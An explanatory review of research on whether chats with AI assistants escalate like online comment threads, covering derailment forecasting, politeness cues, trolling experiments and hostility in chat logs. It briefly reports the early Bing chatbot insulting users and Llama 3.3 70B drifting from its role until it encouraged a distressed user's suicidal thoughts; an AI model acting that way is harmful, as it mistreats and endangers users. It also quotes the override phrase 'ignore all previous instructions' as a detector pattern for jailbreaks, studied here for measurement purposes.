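# Do Chat Models Reproduce the Escalation Dynamics of Online Comment Threads?

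## What it means for a comment thread or an assistant chat to escalate

Online discussions between strangers often begin politely and end in insults. Since 2018 computational linguists have tried to predict when this will happen, mostly in comment threads, which are public written exchanges among several people, such as a Reddit discussion or a Wikipedia talk page where editors argue about what an article should contain. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, programs that generate text by predicting what comes next, and these models learned partly from such arguments. People hold long conversations with assistants and sometimes lose their temper. Whether these chats escalate the way threads do is a question with several parts, and it is easy to mistake an answer to one part for an answer to the whole.

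### Derailment, and seeing it coming

In an invented thread about a railway bridge, Ana asks why the article gives 1911 as the opening year when the local paper has 1912. Ben replies that the source is in the footnote. Ana asks whether he has read the footnote, since it concerns a different bridge. Ben writes, "You could have fixed it yourself instead of asking again." A third editor suggests giving both dates, but neither Ana nor Ben answers her. Ana asks why Ben is always the one who undoes other people's edits. Ben calls her an idiot and tells her to find another hobby.

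Only the last message is a personal attack. The thread derails at that point, meaning that a conversation that had been civil turns into a personal attack. *Conversations Gone Awry* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2018) looked for cases where the attack came "from within", meaning from one of the two people who had opened the exchange, which excludes vandals who turn up only to make trouble. It then tested how well people could predict derailment from the opening. On a balanced set, where guessing would score 50%, people were right 72% of the time about which conversations would derail.

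Escalation is a rise in hostility, or in some other stated quantity, from turn to turn, where a turn is one message by one speaker. It differs from derailment, which is a single event, and either can occur without the other. A thread may grow more hostile for twenty turns while everyone stays within the rules, and a calm thread may end in one outburst. Agreement can also escalate, as when two speakers endorse each other's messages more warmly with each turn.

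A program that detects abusive language would flag only Ben's last message, which is late for a moderator who wanted to step in. A forecaster estimates the chance that the conversation will derail later, and updates it after every turn. In *Conversations Gone Awry, But Then?*, Tran, Gangavarapu and colleagues (2025) write the estimate at time $t$ as $\hat{y}_t = P(\text{event} \mid \text{conversation}(t))$, where the event is a personal attack and $\text{conversation}(t)$ is everything written so far. Forecasters usually raise an alert once the estimate passes a fixed threshold.

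Forecasting an attack is harder than detecting one. *Trouble on the Horizon* (Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2019) gives two reasons, using a real dispute between two Wikipedia editors over the dates of a Belgian political crisis. First, no single comment in the printed excerpt is outright offensive. The tension comes from the sequence, with one editor repeating a question and the other brushing it off, so a program that scores comments one at a time will miss it. Second, no one knows in advance how long a conversation will last, or whether or when an attack will come, so the program cannot wait until, say, the fifth comment to decide. A forecast may also need to fall again. If Ben had apologised after his first sharp remark, a good forecaster would have lowered its estimate, and an observer could not have told whether the earlier alarm was a mistake or a danger that passed.

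### What a chat model is, and what it has in front of it

Developers first pretrain a chat model to predict how a piece of text continues, using an enormous collection of books, news articles, code and web pages. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) includes web forum conversations among its examples of this text, and points out that predicting the next message in a forum discussion means simulating the people in it, with their goals, writing styles and dispositions. The pretrained model can continue almost any text in almost any voice. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant by giving it dialogues between a user and an "Assistant" and adjusting it so that the Assistant's replies become more helpful, accurate and thoughtful, and less harmful.

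A trained chat model bases each reply on the whole conversation so far, including its own earlier messages. Anthropic, which makes Claude, tells developers that its standard interface is stateless, so they must send the full history with each request; a newer option stores the history for them. OpenAI's *Conversation state* describes the same arrangement for its models. An insult from the third turn is therefore still part of the model's input at the thirtieth. Very long sessions are a partial exception, because the software may replace older turns with a summary, a step developers call compaction. Even compaction may not reset the tone. *ContextEcho* (2026), a benchmark of long coding sessions, examined 169 compactions for their effect on persona drift, a model's departure from its usual manner. It found an average change of −0.03, within the ±0.08 band set in advance to mean "no difference".

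### Why chats might behave like threads, and why they might not

One reason to expect a resemblance is the training data, since a model that could not produce Ben's last message would be poor at predicting threads like his. Post-training does not obviously remove this ability, because on Marks and colleagues' account it refines one character out of a large existing repertoire. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) offer some support for this in *The Assistant Axis*. They measured how a model's internal activity differs when it plays different characters. For Gemma 2 27B, where they could compare the versions before and after post-training, the main dimensions of difference were nearly identical. They conclude that post-training "only loosely tethers" a model to its assistant role. This is reason to think that a model can quarrel, but it is little help in predicting how often the assistant will.

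Research on politeness gives a reason to expect that a model able to escalate will also do so. Culpeper and Tantucci (2021), in *The principle of (im)politeness reciprocity*, proposed that people tend to answer politeness with politeness and rudeness with rudeness as a general principle of interaction. They described a mainly moral pressure to keep something like a balance sheet, in which a polite request creates a credit that polite compliance balances, and an insult creates a debit that a counter-insult settles. In their data on requests, matching was by far the most common pattern, and people perceived mismatches as clear deviations. The evidence for rudeness was thin until Culpeper, Tantucci and Field (2025), in *Impoliteness reciprocity online*, compared carefully matched online and face-to-face exchanges and found that the principle held for impoliteness in both. If people answer insults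 with insults in the text a model learns from, then an insult in the conversation should make a rude reply from the model more likely, other things being equal.

Post-training pushes directly against rudeness, and its effect shows in Lu and colleagues' measurements of Llama 3.3 70B. The traits closest to the default assistant included "patient" and "diplomatic", and those furthest from it included "petty" and "sarcastic". The reciprocity principle also has exceptions that fit an assistant rather well. *Can ChatGPT reciprocate impoliteness?*, a later study in the same line of work, notes that a person may decline to return an insult in order to take the moral high ground, and that a much more powerful person may fail to return politeness without anyone finding it strange. A user can close the window, start again or switch to a competitor, while the assistant is there to serve. On that reading,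 the natural outcome is that the user is rude and the assistant stays patient.

A chat also has no audience to join in or to impress. Rains, Coe and colleagues (2025), in *Incivility in Online Discussion as a Collective Phenomenon*, treat rudeness in news comments as something a community builds together over a sequence of messages, and a conversation between one person and a program has no such community. This doesn't necessarily make escalation less likely, because third parties can also restrain a dispute. In face-to-face disputes, according to *Can ChatGPT reciprocate impoliteness?*, a person whom several others attack tends to stop retaliating. A chat also has no one to play the role of the peacemaker in the thread about the bridge.

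Two Wikipedia editors may hold grudges, since both can remember their last quarrel when they meet again. An assistant's record of a conversation normally ends with the session unless a developer has added some form of memory. This is a good reason to doubt that feuds will carry over from one chat to the next, even though the user remembers the quarrel. The lack of memory between sessions matters very little within a single long chat, because the model produces its next reply from text that includes the whole quarrel.

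### Four claims

"Chats escalate like threads" can mean that users grow hostile, that the assistant does, that each makes the other more hostile, or that the cues that precede attacks in threads also precede them in chats. Each claim needs separate evidence, since it could easily turn out, for instance, that only users escalate.

Escalation here means a rise in directed hostility, which is insult, threat or coercion aimed at the other speaker. Asking for a villain's threatening speech doesn't count. Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, examined 223 user messages that a standard content filter had flagged for harassment or hate but their own list of hostile phrases had not caught, and judged that only 8.1% targeted the assistant. The claim that users escalate gains support if those who began civilly direct more hostility at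 the assistant later in the same conversation. A flat level would weaken it, as would finding most of the hostility in the opening message, before the assistant has done anything. Average hostility can rise in later turns without any individual becoming angrier if contented users get their answer and leave. Combining different kinds of hostility can instead hide escalation, because Zeng and colleagues found that attempts to talk a model out of its rules cluster in the first message, while insults and threats build up over a session.

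Evidence that an assistant escalates would be a growing share of replies that insult, mock or show contempt for the user, as the early Bing chatbot did. The claim would fail if the replies stayed civil as the user's abuse mounted. Refusing to continue does not count as hostility. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) contains a usable scoring rule, which counts sarcasm, contempt and telling the user off as lashing out, but not a calm, firm boundary or a slightly curt reply. The rule also counts a collapse into distress as a loss of composure. That is reasonable for its purpose, but a test for escalation should score distress separately, because a distressed reply doesn't attack anyone.

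Mutual driving is the hardest of the four to establish, because both sides can grow more hostile without either affecting the other. If the assistant's code keeps failing, for example, the user may get angrier and the assistant terser without either change causing the other. Comparisons between assistants can also mislead, because hostile users may prefer certain models. Zeng and colleagues found that models differed far more in the hostility of users' first messages than in the hostility that followed a reply, so a model that receives a lot of abuse has not necessarily provoked it. Good evidence would come from changing one side's message while keeping everything before it fixed, and finding that the other side's next message becomes more or less hostile as a result. This has to hold in both directions. If the user's anger follows the same course whatever the assistant replies, the driving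 is not mutual.

The claim about shared cues concerns the part of a conversation that is still civil. Zhang and colleagues found that threads which opened with forceful questions, or with language addressed directly at the other person, were less likely to stay civil than threads which opened with hedged remarks such as "it seems" or "I don't think". For the claim to hold in chats, the same cues would have to distinguish chats that later turn hostile from otherwise similar chats that do not. The claim fails if something threads lack, such as a third wrong answer to the same request, distinguishes them instead. The cues may not carry over, because a question like "Why does this function return zero?" might sound brusque on a talk page but is what people use an assistant for.

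### Replayed and live tests, characters and assistants

In a replayed test, the experimenter fixes one side's turns in advance, so the model's replies cannot change them. This is easy to arrange because the experimenter supplies the conversation history as text, and according to Anthropic's documentation, earlier assistant messages need not have come from Claude. In *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sent eight assistants scripts of five messages that ran from a neutral request through frustration and insult to sustained abuse. Every assistant faced the same provocation, which makes the comparison between them fair. But in four of the conversations, the assistant said at the fourth turn that it would not continue, and the fifth message arrived anyway. A script like this can show whether the assistant escalates, but not whether a different reply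 would have calmed the user down.

In a live test, each side answers what the other has just written, and only this design lets a feedback loop form. Lu and colleagues ran such a test with simulated users, one of them in emotional distress. In the conversation with that user, Llama 3.3 70B drifted so far from its usual role that it encouraged suicidal thoughts. But no two live runs are alike, and a simulated user is usually another language model trained to be polite, so a calm result may reflect the simulator as much as the assistant. Logs of real conversations avoid the simulator problem, but researchers cannot control who says what to whom.

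Whether the model speaks as itself or as a character also matters. *Can ChatGPT reciprocate impoliteness?* replayed real arguments over parking spaces to ChatGPT and asked at each step for "the most plausible response" by one named speaker to another. ChatGPT eventually produced insults and a threat to scratch someone's car, but it was playing a character. A threat is a plausible next line for a furious driver, so the result shows that the model can predict how a quarrel might continue. Guey and colleagues added no instructions of their own and addressed the abuse to the assistant itself, so their results bear on how it behaves when a user becomes abusive.

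The boundary between a model playing a character and speaking as itself is not perfectly sharp. Marks and colleagues consider the assistant itself a character that post-training has made the default, and Lu and colleagues' results suggest that a long conversation can make a model keep to that character less consistently. A workable test is whether someone has asked the model to speak as somebody else.

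## Finding the cues that come before hostility in comment threads

To find out whether the same cues precede hostility in chats, researchers first need a reliable list of the cues in threads. Such a list is hard to compile because personal attacks are rare and cluster around subjects such as politics and religion, so a simple comparison of hostile and friendly threads would mostly show which subjects people fight about. Much of the research therefore relies on two collections of matched conversations, one from Wikipedia and one from Reddit. Every result based on these collections depends on how their creators defined an attack.

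### Two collections of derailed threads

Zhang and colleagues reconstructed about 50 million conversations from the edit history of English Wikipedia's talk pages. Only about 1% of Wikipedia comments are antisocial, so they first picked out candidates with Perspective, a program that scores how toxic a comment is. A conversation became a candidate if some comment after the first exchange scored at least 0.6 and every comment before it scored below 0.4. Three crowdworkers then judged whether each candidate's last comment was a personal attack on someone else in the conversation. All three had to agree, and they did for only 14% of the candidates. Other workers checked that nothing before the attack was rude, which removed 5% of the remaining conversations.

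The researchers then matched each conversation that derailed with one on the same talk page that stayed civil, as close in time as possible, and discarded any they could not match. This left 635 pairs, or 1,270 conversations, with an average of 4.6 comments each. Because both conversations in a pair are about the same article, differences between them are unlikely to be due only to subject. Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil later used the same procedure to expand the collection to 4,188 conversations, concentrating on longer ones with at least four comments before the attack.

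The strict selection procedure excludes a good deal. Perspective may filter out politely worded contempt before a person reads it. The unanimity rule also removes comments that people interpret differently, such as one editor's remark that Wikipedia has to document things "however ridiculous we find them". More important for a comparison with chats, the check for earlier rudeness removes threads in which people were rude to each other and then reconciled. Kim, Nguyen and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2026) give this as their reason for working mainly with Reddit in *Wait! There's a Way Out*. The Wikipedia collection is useful for studying the first signs of trouble but poorly suited to studying recovery.

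The Reddit collection comes from ChangeMyView, a forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil labelled the conversations using moderators' decisions instead of crowdworkers' judgements. A conversation counts as derailed if a moderator removed a comment under the forum's Rule 2, "Don't be rude or hostile to other users", and its writer had already taken part in the conversation. Each derailed conversation is paired with a civil one from the replies to the same original post. The first version had 6,842 conversations. Tran and colleagues extended the collection to 2022 and count 19,578. Kim and colleagues give 20,576 for the same set, but 19,578 is the safer figure because Tran and colleagues built it.

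Removals are useful labels because they reflect what moderators of a working forum found intolerable. But moderators miss things, so a conversation labeled civil may still contain an insult. No one checked that the earlier comments in derailed conversations were civil either, so a phrase that seems to predict the removed comment may belong to a quarrel that began several turns earlier. Derailed conversations make up half of each collection by design, so neither can show how often threads normally derail.

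### How threads that derail begin

Zhang and colleagues looked only at the first comment and first reply in each of the 1,270 Wikipedia conversations. They had filtered out insults, so they searched for politeness strategies, which the linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson described in 1987. Some of these, like thanks and greetings, build rapport, and others, like hedges, make a remark less of an imposition. The researchers added two markers of bluntness: direct questions ("Why's there no mention of it?") and sentences that begin with "you" or "your".

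They also wanted to capture what an opening comment is for, whatever its wording. Their method rests on the idea that comments with the same function tend to get the same sort of reply. They had a program group common phrasings by the replies that usually followed, using a separate set of talk-page conversations, and settled on six types:

- factual checks, which state or dispute what is true of the article's subject;
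- moderation, meaning rebukes and disputes about blocks or undone edits;
- coordination, where an editor offers help, asks for it or announces a plan;
- casual remarks;
- action statements, which request or explain particular edits;
- opinions, as in "I think that it should be the other way around".

For each cue they compared how common it was in the two halves of the collection. If $p_a$ is the share of derailing conversations that contain the cue and $p_c$ the share of civil ones, the measure is the log-odds ratio

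$$\log \frac{p_a/(1-p_a)}{p_c/(1-p_c)}.$$

Zero means that the cue is equally common in both, and a positive value means that it is more common before attacks.

Direct questions and sentences starting with "you" were more common in the first comments of conversations that later derailed ($p < 0.001$ for each), as were factual checks ($p < 0.05$). Greetings were more common in the first comments of conversations that stayed civil ($p < 0.001$), as were hedges ($p < 0.01$), thanks, coordination and opinions ($p < 0.05$ for the last three). In first replies, the clearest difference was in pronouns. Replies that used "you" more often tended to precede attacks, while replies with sentences starting with "I" or "we" tended to precede continued civility ($p < 0.001$ for both).

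Testing dozens of cues will produce a few that look significant by luck, so a Bonferroni correction requires stronger evidence for each one. After the correction, factual checks, opinions, thanks in the first comment and the word-list measure of hedging in the first comment were no longer significant. The study therefore gives better support to the popular claim that blunt openings turn conversations hostile than to the claim that hedged openings keep them civil.

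The effects may also be small. Zhang and colleagues treated a log-odds ratio of 0.2 as the smallest worth highlighting, which is a difference in odds of a factor of about 1.22. If one conversation in a hundred derailed without a cue of that strength, about 1.2 in a hundred would derail with it. Some cues are stronger, but no single one would justify intervening in a conversation.

A program that combined all 50 politeness and comment-type measures picked the derailing conversation out of a pair 61.6% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Politeness strategies alone gave 60.5%, the same as Perspective's toxicity scores, even though Perspective had helped select the data. Adding the toxicity scores to the other cues raised accuracy to 64.9%. The editors' experience and whether they were anonymous hardly helped (51.2%). People chose correctly 72% of the time, but that figure comes from the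 majority vote of three volunteers on 100 pairs, so the gap of about ten points between people and the 61.6% program is approximate.

The opening of a conversation carries information about what happens several turns later. Zhang and colleagues tested the cues on the 282 pairs where the first attack came after the fourth comment. The cues should work worst on these pairs if they only detect a quarrel that has already begun. Accuracy was 67.4%, while simple word counts and a list of positive and negative words fell to chance.

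### Who gives the first sign

Sometimes both people are blunt before one attacks the other. In 608 conversations, the eventual attacker (or that person's counterpart in the civil half) wrote first. Within this group, both people used more direct language at the start of conversations that derailed than at the start of those that stayed civil. The person later attacked was especially likely to answer with "you" ($p < 0.001$), which Zhang and colleagues read as pushing back against a hint of aggression, and perhaps escalating it. In the other 662, where the future attacker wrote the first reply, the opening comment looked much more like an ordinary one, and the warning signs became pronounced once the attacker replied.

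This is only a small piece of evidence for mutual driving in threads, because both editors may have been annoyed about something that happened on another page. The curtness would then be a symptom of that annoyance rather than a cause of the attack. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their results are correlations and that finding causes would take randomised experiments.

### Two openings on one talk page

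Zhang and colleagues print the openings of two conversations about the Dyatlov Pass incident, in which nine hikers died in the Urals in 1959. These openings show what the cues look like in practice and how easily someone could misapply them.

The conversation that derailed opens with "Why there's no mention of it here?", a direct question which implies that somebody was wrong to leave something out. A second question follows at once, and there is no greeting or thanks. The editor admits that the evidence has weak points, which ought to soften the complaint, but does so with a dig at "the standards of sources some require". The first reply begins "So what you're saying is" and asks whether the article should include a bad source just because it exists. It uses a second-person pronoun, which Zhang and colleagues found to be more common before attacks. It also answers a question with a question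 and restates the first editor's view in a form that the editor would hardly accept. Nobody has insulted anybody at this point, but later one editor tells another, "you're coming off as a total d\*\*k".

The conversation that stayed civil also opens with a question, about whether Wikipedia considers a certain newspaper reliable, but it differs in what comes next. The editor hedges ("It seems"), says they plan to look for other sources and perhaps rewrite the article, and hedges again ("I don't think"). The plan resembles the coordination type of opening. The reply hedges and begins with "I" ("I would assume"), then answers the question.

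A program that only checked whether the first comment contained a question would treat the two alike, and it would flag a large share of ordinary chats with an assistant.

Studies of other sites found broadly similar wording cues. *Identifying Constructive Conflict in Online Discussions through Controversial yet Toxicity Resilient Posts* (2025) found that posts with civil wording attracted less toxicity, and that posts with name-calling attracted more, but only when they were controversial. On GitHub, where programmers discuss shared code, *Toxicity Ahead* (2025) found "you" and question words among the cues at the point of derailment, though the associations were weak (0.05 to 0.13 on a scale up to 1).

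### A bad mood and a bad example

None of this shows that one person's rudeness makes another person rude. Cheng, Bernstein and colleagues (2017) tested that directly in *Anyone Can Become a Troll*, along with the effect of mood. Their 667 participants, recruited on a site for paid online tasks, first took a five-minute quiz. Half got easy questions, such as unscrambling "PAPHY", and half got hard ones, such as "DEANYON". The program then told them how their scores compared with a made-up average of eight out of fifteen. Participants averaged 11.2 right answers on the easy quiz and 1.9 on the hard one. On a standard questionnaire, those who took the hard quiz reported feeling angrier, more tired and more tense than those who took the easy one.

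Everyone then joined a comment section under an article arguing that women should vote for Hillary Clinton over Bernie Sanders. Half of them saw three trolling comments first, including one that called Clinton a "soon-to-be felon". The other half saw milder disagreement. The researchers ran eight separate discussions for each combination of quiz and comments, so that one nasty participant could not skew the results for a whole condition. Two raters then judged whether each post was trolling, without knowing which condition it came from.

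| | Mild first comments | Trolling first comments |
|---|---|---|
| Easy quiz | 35% | 47% |
| Hard quiz | 49% | 68% |

The percentages are shares of participants' posts that the raters judged to be trolling. In a statistical model, a bad mood raised the odds of trolling by 89% and seeing the trolling comments raised them by 68%. There was no significant evidence that the two together raised the odds more than their separate effects would predict.

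The 35% trolling rate in the most favourable condition is based on a broad definition, which covered anything offensive, irrelevant or designed to provoke. A stray remark about Ted Cruz's chances counted along with "What a dumb c\*\*\*". The participants were also paid, had to post at least once, and wrote under random usernames. The absolute rates are therefore weak evidence about ordinary comment sections or about personal attacks in particular. The differences between conditions are more trustworthy because the researchers decided who got which quiz and which comments.

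Cheng and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in 16.5 million posts on CNN.com, using readers' abuse flags as a stand-in for trolling. They took reply chains of at least five posts in which the fifth post was its writer's first in the chain. That post was flagged 2% of the time when none of the first four were, 7% when one was, and 49% when all four were. A flag on the fourth post mattered more than a flag on the first.

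Four flagged posts in a row probably mean that the subject is inflammatory and attracts angry people, so the jump from 2% to 49% should not be attributed to bad example alone. Cheng and colleagues also compared reply chains under the same article, leaving out posts by whoever started the chain. Later posts were flagged 9.6% of the time when the first post was flagged and 5.9% when it was not. This difference is much smaller but still clear, and it is consistent with the experiment.

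Bad temper also carried over from one discussion to the next. Among users with no earlier flags, those who had just received one were about twice as likely to get another on their next post in a different discussion (4.6% against 2.1%). The chance was highest within about five minutes and then declined. Having taken part in a chain where someone else's post was flagged made a smaller difference (2.2% against 1.7%). Cheng and colleagues take this as a sign of lingering mood. Character could also explain part of the pattern, since people with better self-control may both wait longer before posting and behave better. But 26% of all flagged posts came from users with no flags in earlier discussions, and a small group of habitual trolls cannot account for those posts.

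Mood and bad example work differently in a chat with an assistant. A user may well arrive in a bad mood, which would make the first message hostile before the assistant has replied. But the user sees no comments from strangers, so if hostile messages lead to more of them, the examples have to come from the assistant or from the user's own earlier messages.

### After the first sharp remark

People tend to answer rudeness with rudeness, and Culpeper and colleagues found this reciprocity both online and face to face. They found little difference in how common rudeness was overall, but it spread differently in the two settings. The differences were in the part third parties played, how escalation occurred, and the use of sarcasm and resonance (echoing the other speaker's words).

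Third parties can make a comment thread more hostile. *The Chilling* (2025), a study of coordinated attacks on journalists, found that both attackers and bystanders wrote more toxic messages deeper into a thread, while supporters appeared only near the start. The tone of such a thread may therefore worsen partly because the supporters have left. A chat between one user and one assistant has no third parties who could leave.

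Reciprocity can't be the whole explanation, since many tense threads calm down. Kim and colleagues offer some evidence on what people write when that happens. Each time a forecaster was about to raise an alert, they simulated ten possible next replies and held the alert back if most of them looked calm. They then compared the real replies that followed held-back alerts with those that followed raised alerts, looking for three-word phrases more typical of one group than the other.

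After the alerts that stood, people more often found fault ("the fact that you"), judged the other person's character ("people like you", "you sound like") and asked confrontational questions ("why don't you"). After the held-back alerts, people more often softened a claim ("would argue that"), put the disagreement as a hypothetical ("even if you", "would you say") or discussed what a term meant ("use the word"). Because "you" occurs in both groups, a simple count of pronouns would not distinguish a reply that says what kind of person you are from one that asks what you would say about a certain case.

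Kim and colleagues made these lists by sorting replies according to their system's classifications, and some of the conversations in the calmer group derailed anyway. They also left out the attacks, so the phrases come from the replies in between. The lists are quite noisy. The calmer phrases include "right to life", presumably because of what those threads were about, and "you're not", which doesn't sound conciliatory. The broad contrast between judging a person and clarifying a claim seems believable, especially since it resembles what Zhang and colleagues found in openings, but any particular phrase could be there by chance.

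One of their examples, from a thread about Leonardo DiCaprio's much younger girlfriends, is useful to compare with the Dyatlov Pass exchange. A commenter asked another user what their opinion was, then guessed at a rather extreme version of it. The comment looks very like the reply that began "So what you're saying is", and the forecaster's estimate of derailment rose to its highest point in the thread. But the commenter then explained that they found the other user's position unclear and were asking in good faith, and moderators never had to remove a comment. The same kind of question can be a jab or an honest attempt to understand, and sometimes only the next few turns show which it was.

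### Cues to look for in chats

Later tests can look for the cues below, but their wording won't always mean the same thing to an assistant as to another editor. If post-training makes a model thank the user and hedge in almost every reply, those cues can't help separate the chats that turn hostile from those that don't. The cues in the user's messages are more likely to vary from chat to chat.

| Cue | What tends to follow in threads | Evidence | Likely complication in chats |
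|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question in the first comment | Attack | Zhang and colleagues: $p < 0.001$ | Questions are the normal way to use an assistant |
| First comment has a sentence starting with "you" or "your" | Attack | Zhang and colleagues: $p < 0.001$ | Users also give instructions this way |
| More "you" in the first reply | Attack | Zhang and colleagues: $p < 0.001$ | An assistant says "you" when giving advice |
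| First comment disputes or asserts a fact | Attack | Zhang and colleagues: not significant after correction | Correcting an assistant's mistake is routine |
| Greeting in the first comment | Civility | Zhang and colleagues: $p < 0.001$ | Many users may skip greetings with a program |
| Thanks, hedges or opinions in the first comment | Civility | Zhang and colleagues: mostly not significant after correction | Common in assistants' replies whatever the user's mood |
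| Offer or request to work together | Civility | Zhang and colleagues: $p < 0.05$ | Nearly every task begins with a request |
| First reply has a sentence starting with "I" or "we" | Civility | Zhang and colleagues: $p < 0.001$ | May reflect an assistant's house style |
| Hostile comments earlier in the discussion | More trolling | Cheng and colleagues: 35% to 47% in the experiment | Must come from the user or the assistant |
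| Bad mood from elsewhere | More trolling | Cheng and colleagues: 35% to 49% in the experiment | May show in the first message |
| Fault-finding, judging character or confrontational questions at a tense moment | Continued tension | Kim and colleagues: sorted by the system's decision | Blaming the assistant for an error may be fair comment |
| Softening, hypotheticals or clarifying a term at a tense moment | Easing of tension | Kim and colleagues: sorted by the system's decision | An assistant may do this by default |

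## Measuring hostility in real chats with assistants

To look for these cues in chats, researchers first need to know which chats turned hostile. Reddit has moderators who remove rude comments, but nobody moderates a private conversation with an assistant, so researchers have to search the logs themselves. Zeng and colleagues searched LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million conversations. They kept the 777,453 in English, which contain 1,498,473 user messages, just under two per conversation.

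The conversations date from April to August 2023, and more than half of the replies came from Vicuna-13B, a small open model that was already weak next to GPT-4. People went to the two websites involved, the Vicuna demo and Chatbot Arena, to try out and compare models, and many tried to get the models to break their rules or write pornography. The absolute rates below therefore don't describe ordinary use of an assistant, in 2023 or now. The patterns within conversations are more likely to generalize, but that needs checking against newer logs.

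### Two detectors that barely agree

Zeng and colleagues used two detectors. One is a set of text patterns that matches phrases such as "you are useless" and "ignore all previous instructions". The other is OpenAI's moderation classifier, which scores text for toxic content. The collection included the classifier's results for every message, and the comparison uses its harassment and hate labels.

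The word list flagged 31,755 user messages and the classifier flagged 16,484, but only 3,240 messages were on both lists. The detectors still agreed about 97% of all messages, simply because most messages are harmless and neither detector flagged them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this kind of empty agreement:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of messages on which the detectors agreed, and $p_e$ is the share expected if each detector flagged messages at random at its own usual rate. With $p_o = 0.972$ and $p_e = 0.968$, kappa is 0.12, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

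The two measures disagree because one detects toxic content and the other detects pressure or attacks on the assistant. For example, "Ignore all previous instructions" pressures the assistant without any toxic language, while a request for a racist joke is toxic but doesn't attack the assistant.

Both detectors also raise many false alarms. Zeng and colleagues had a version of Claude judge samples of flagged messages. One of the researchers rechecked 107 of these judgments without seeing Claude's answers, and agreed with 83% to 100% of them depending on the task. The table shows how often the word list's flags were correct. A jailbreak is an attempt to persuade a model to break its rules.

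| Word-list category | User messages flagged | Flags that were right | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 0.43% | 82.4% | 0.35% |
| Sexual coercion | 0.45% | 73.1% | 0.32% |
| Profanity | 0.79% | 11.5% | 0.09% |
| Aggressive demands | 0.45% | 16.5% | 0.07% |
| Insults | 0.086% | 30.0% | 0.03% |
| Threats | 0.023% | 49.3% | 0.01% |
| False claims of authority | 0.002% | 39.1% | under 0.001% |
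| Hatred of a group | 0.010% | 1.3% | under 0.001% |

Most of the profanity was in stories, role-play or pasted text. Many of the "aggressive demands" were also harmless, because the list of phrases counted as demands includes "yes or no", which people add to ordinary questions.

The same correction can be applied to the two detectors combined. Of the 28,515 messages that only the word list flagged, about 39.5% were real cases, as were 35.0% of the 3,240 that both flagged and 8.1% of the 13,244 that only the classifier flagged. In total, that is roughly 13,500 real cases, or 0.90% of user messages, compared with 3.0% in the raw count.

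Even 0.90% is too high as an estimate of how often users attack the assistant, since it includes many sexual requests. The corrected rates for profanity, insults and threats add up to about 0.13%, or one message in 800. However, both detectors miss some mistreatment. One of the researchers read 29 messages that neither had flagged and found mistreatment in four. If that share held across all the data, the true rate would be many times 0.90%, but the 29 messages came from a small part of the data. All four cases were sexual solicitation or pressure to role-play, so they are weak evidence of how many insults the detectors miss. The detectors would miss a contemptuous message that contained no listed phrase.

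Developers use word lists in live products too. Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic’s Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear* reported that code Anthropic accidentally leaked on 31 March 2026 appeared to scan messages to its coding assistant for signs of frustration. According to Futurism, the phrases included "wtf" and "this sucks", and the product's creator, Boris Cherny, said the count was one signal of whether people were having a good experience. The count seems sensible for that purpose, but as a measure of hostility towards the assistant it would have the same problem as the profanity list, because "this sucks" may well refer to the user's own code.

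### How hostility changes over a conversation

Zeng and colleagues plotted the flags over the first twelve user messages. They classified jailbreaks, demands and false claims of authority as coercive, and classified profanity, insults, threats and group hatred as affective.

Coercive messages make up 1.14% of first messages and 0.53% of second messages, then rise to only 0.74% by the twelfth. Many are ready-made. About two thirds of the messages flagged as jailbreaks are exact copies of an earlier flagged message. Someone who opens a chat by pasting in a jailbreak is more like the vandals that Zhang and colleagues excluded from their Wikipedia data than like an editor who loses patience.

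The rate of affective flags starts at 0.84%, dips slightly, and climbs to 1.25% by the twelfth message. To check whether the rise came only from contented users leaving, Zeng and colleagues also followed just the conversations that lasted at least twelve user messages. The rate in those conversations rose from 0.53% at the second message to 1.25% at the twelfth. They began calmer than average (the overall rate at the second message was about 0.77%), so drop-out hides part of the rise. Consistent with this, *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026), a study of why people stop using ChatGPT, found that frustrated messages such as "thats still wrong" were among the strongest signs that a user would not continue.

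The 1.25% is a raw count of flags, most of them for profanity. If the detector were equally accurate at every point in a conversation, only about one in seven of these flags would be a real attack on the assistant. But its accuracy may vary, because long sessions could contain more role-play, and characters swearing at each other would produce the same curve without any user getting angrier. The result is good evidence that swearing becomes more common as chats go on, but rather weak evidence that users turn on the assistant. It also doesn't separate users who began civilly from those who were hostile from the start.

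### What follows an apology or a refusal

A sharper test is to look at what the assistant wrote just before a hostile message. Every user message after the first has a reply before it, which gives 721,020 pairs of a reply and the message that follows. Zeng and colleagues marked each reply that contained an apology or a refusal and fitted a logistic regression, which in outline is

$$\log\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} = \alpha + \beta_A A_{t-1} + \beta_R R_{t-1} + \gamma \cdot x_{t-1} + \delta H_{t-1}.$$

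$p_t$ is the chance that the word list flags the user's message $t$. $A_{t-1}$ and $R_{t-1}$ are 1 if the reply before it apologised or refused, respectively, and 0 otherwise. The controls in $x_{t-1}$ include the reply's length and its position in the conversation, and $H_{t-1}$ indicates whether the word list flagged the user's previous message. $e^{\beta_A}$ is an odds ratio. A value of 2 would mean that an apology doubles the odds that the next message is hostile, with the other variables in the equation held fixed.

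| What the regression includes | Odds ratio after an apology | Odds ratio after a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Apology alone, or refusal alone | 1.94 | 2.17 |
| Both, with controls | 1.56 | 1.97 |
| Both, with controls and earlier hostility | 1.25 | 1.72 |

Some of the first drop comes from overlap, since "I'm sorry, but I can't" is both an apology and a refusal. The second drop matters more. A user whose previous message was hostile had about 27 times the odds of sending another hostile one, a much larger effect than that of anything in the reply. So much of the link between apologies and hostility comes from users who were already hostile. The remaining link is modest but doesn't seem to be a quirk of the word list, because the moderation classifier's labels give 1.64 for apologies and 1.60 for refusals with the same controls.

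The word list flagged 3.16% of the messages that followed an apology and 1.66% of the others, a difference of about 15 messages per thousand.

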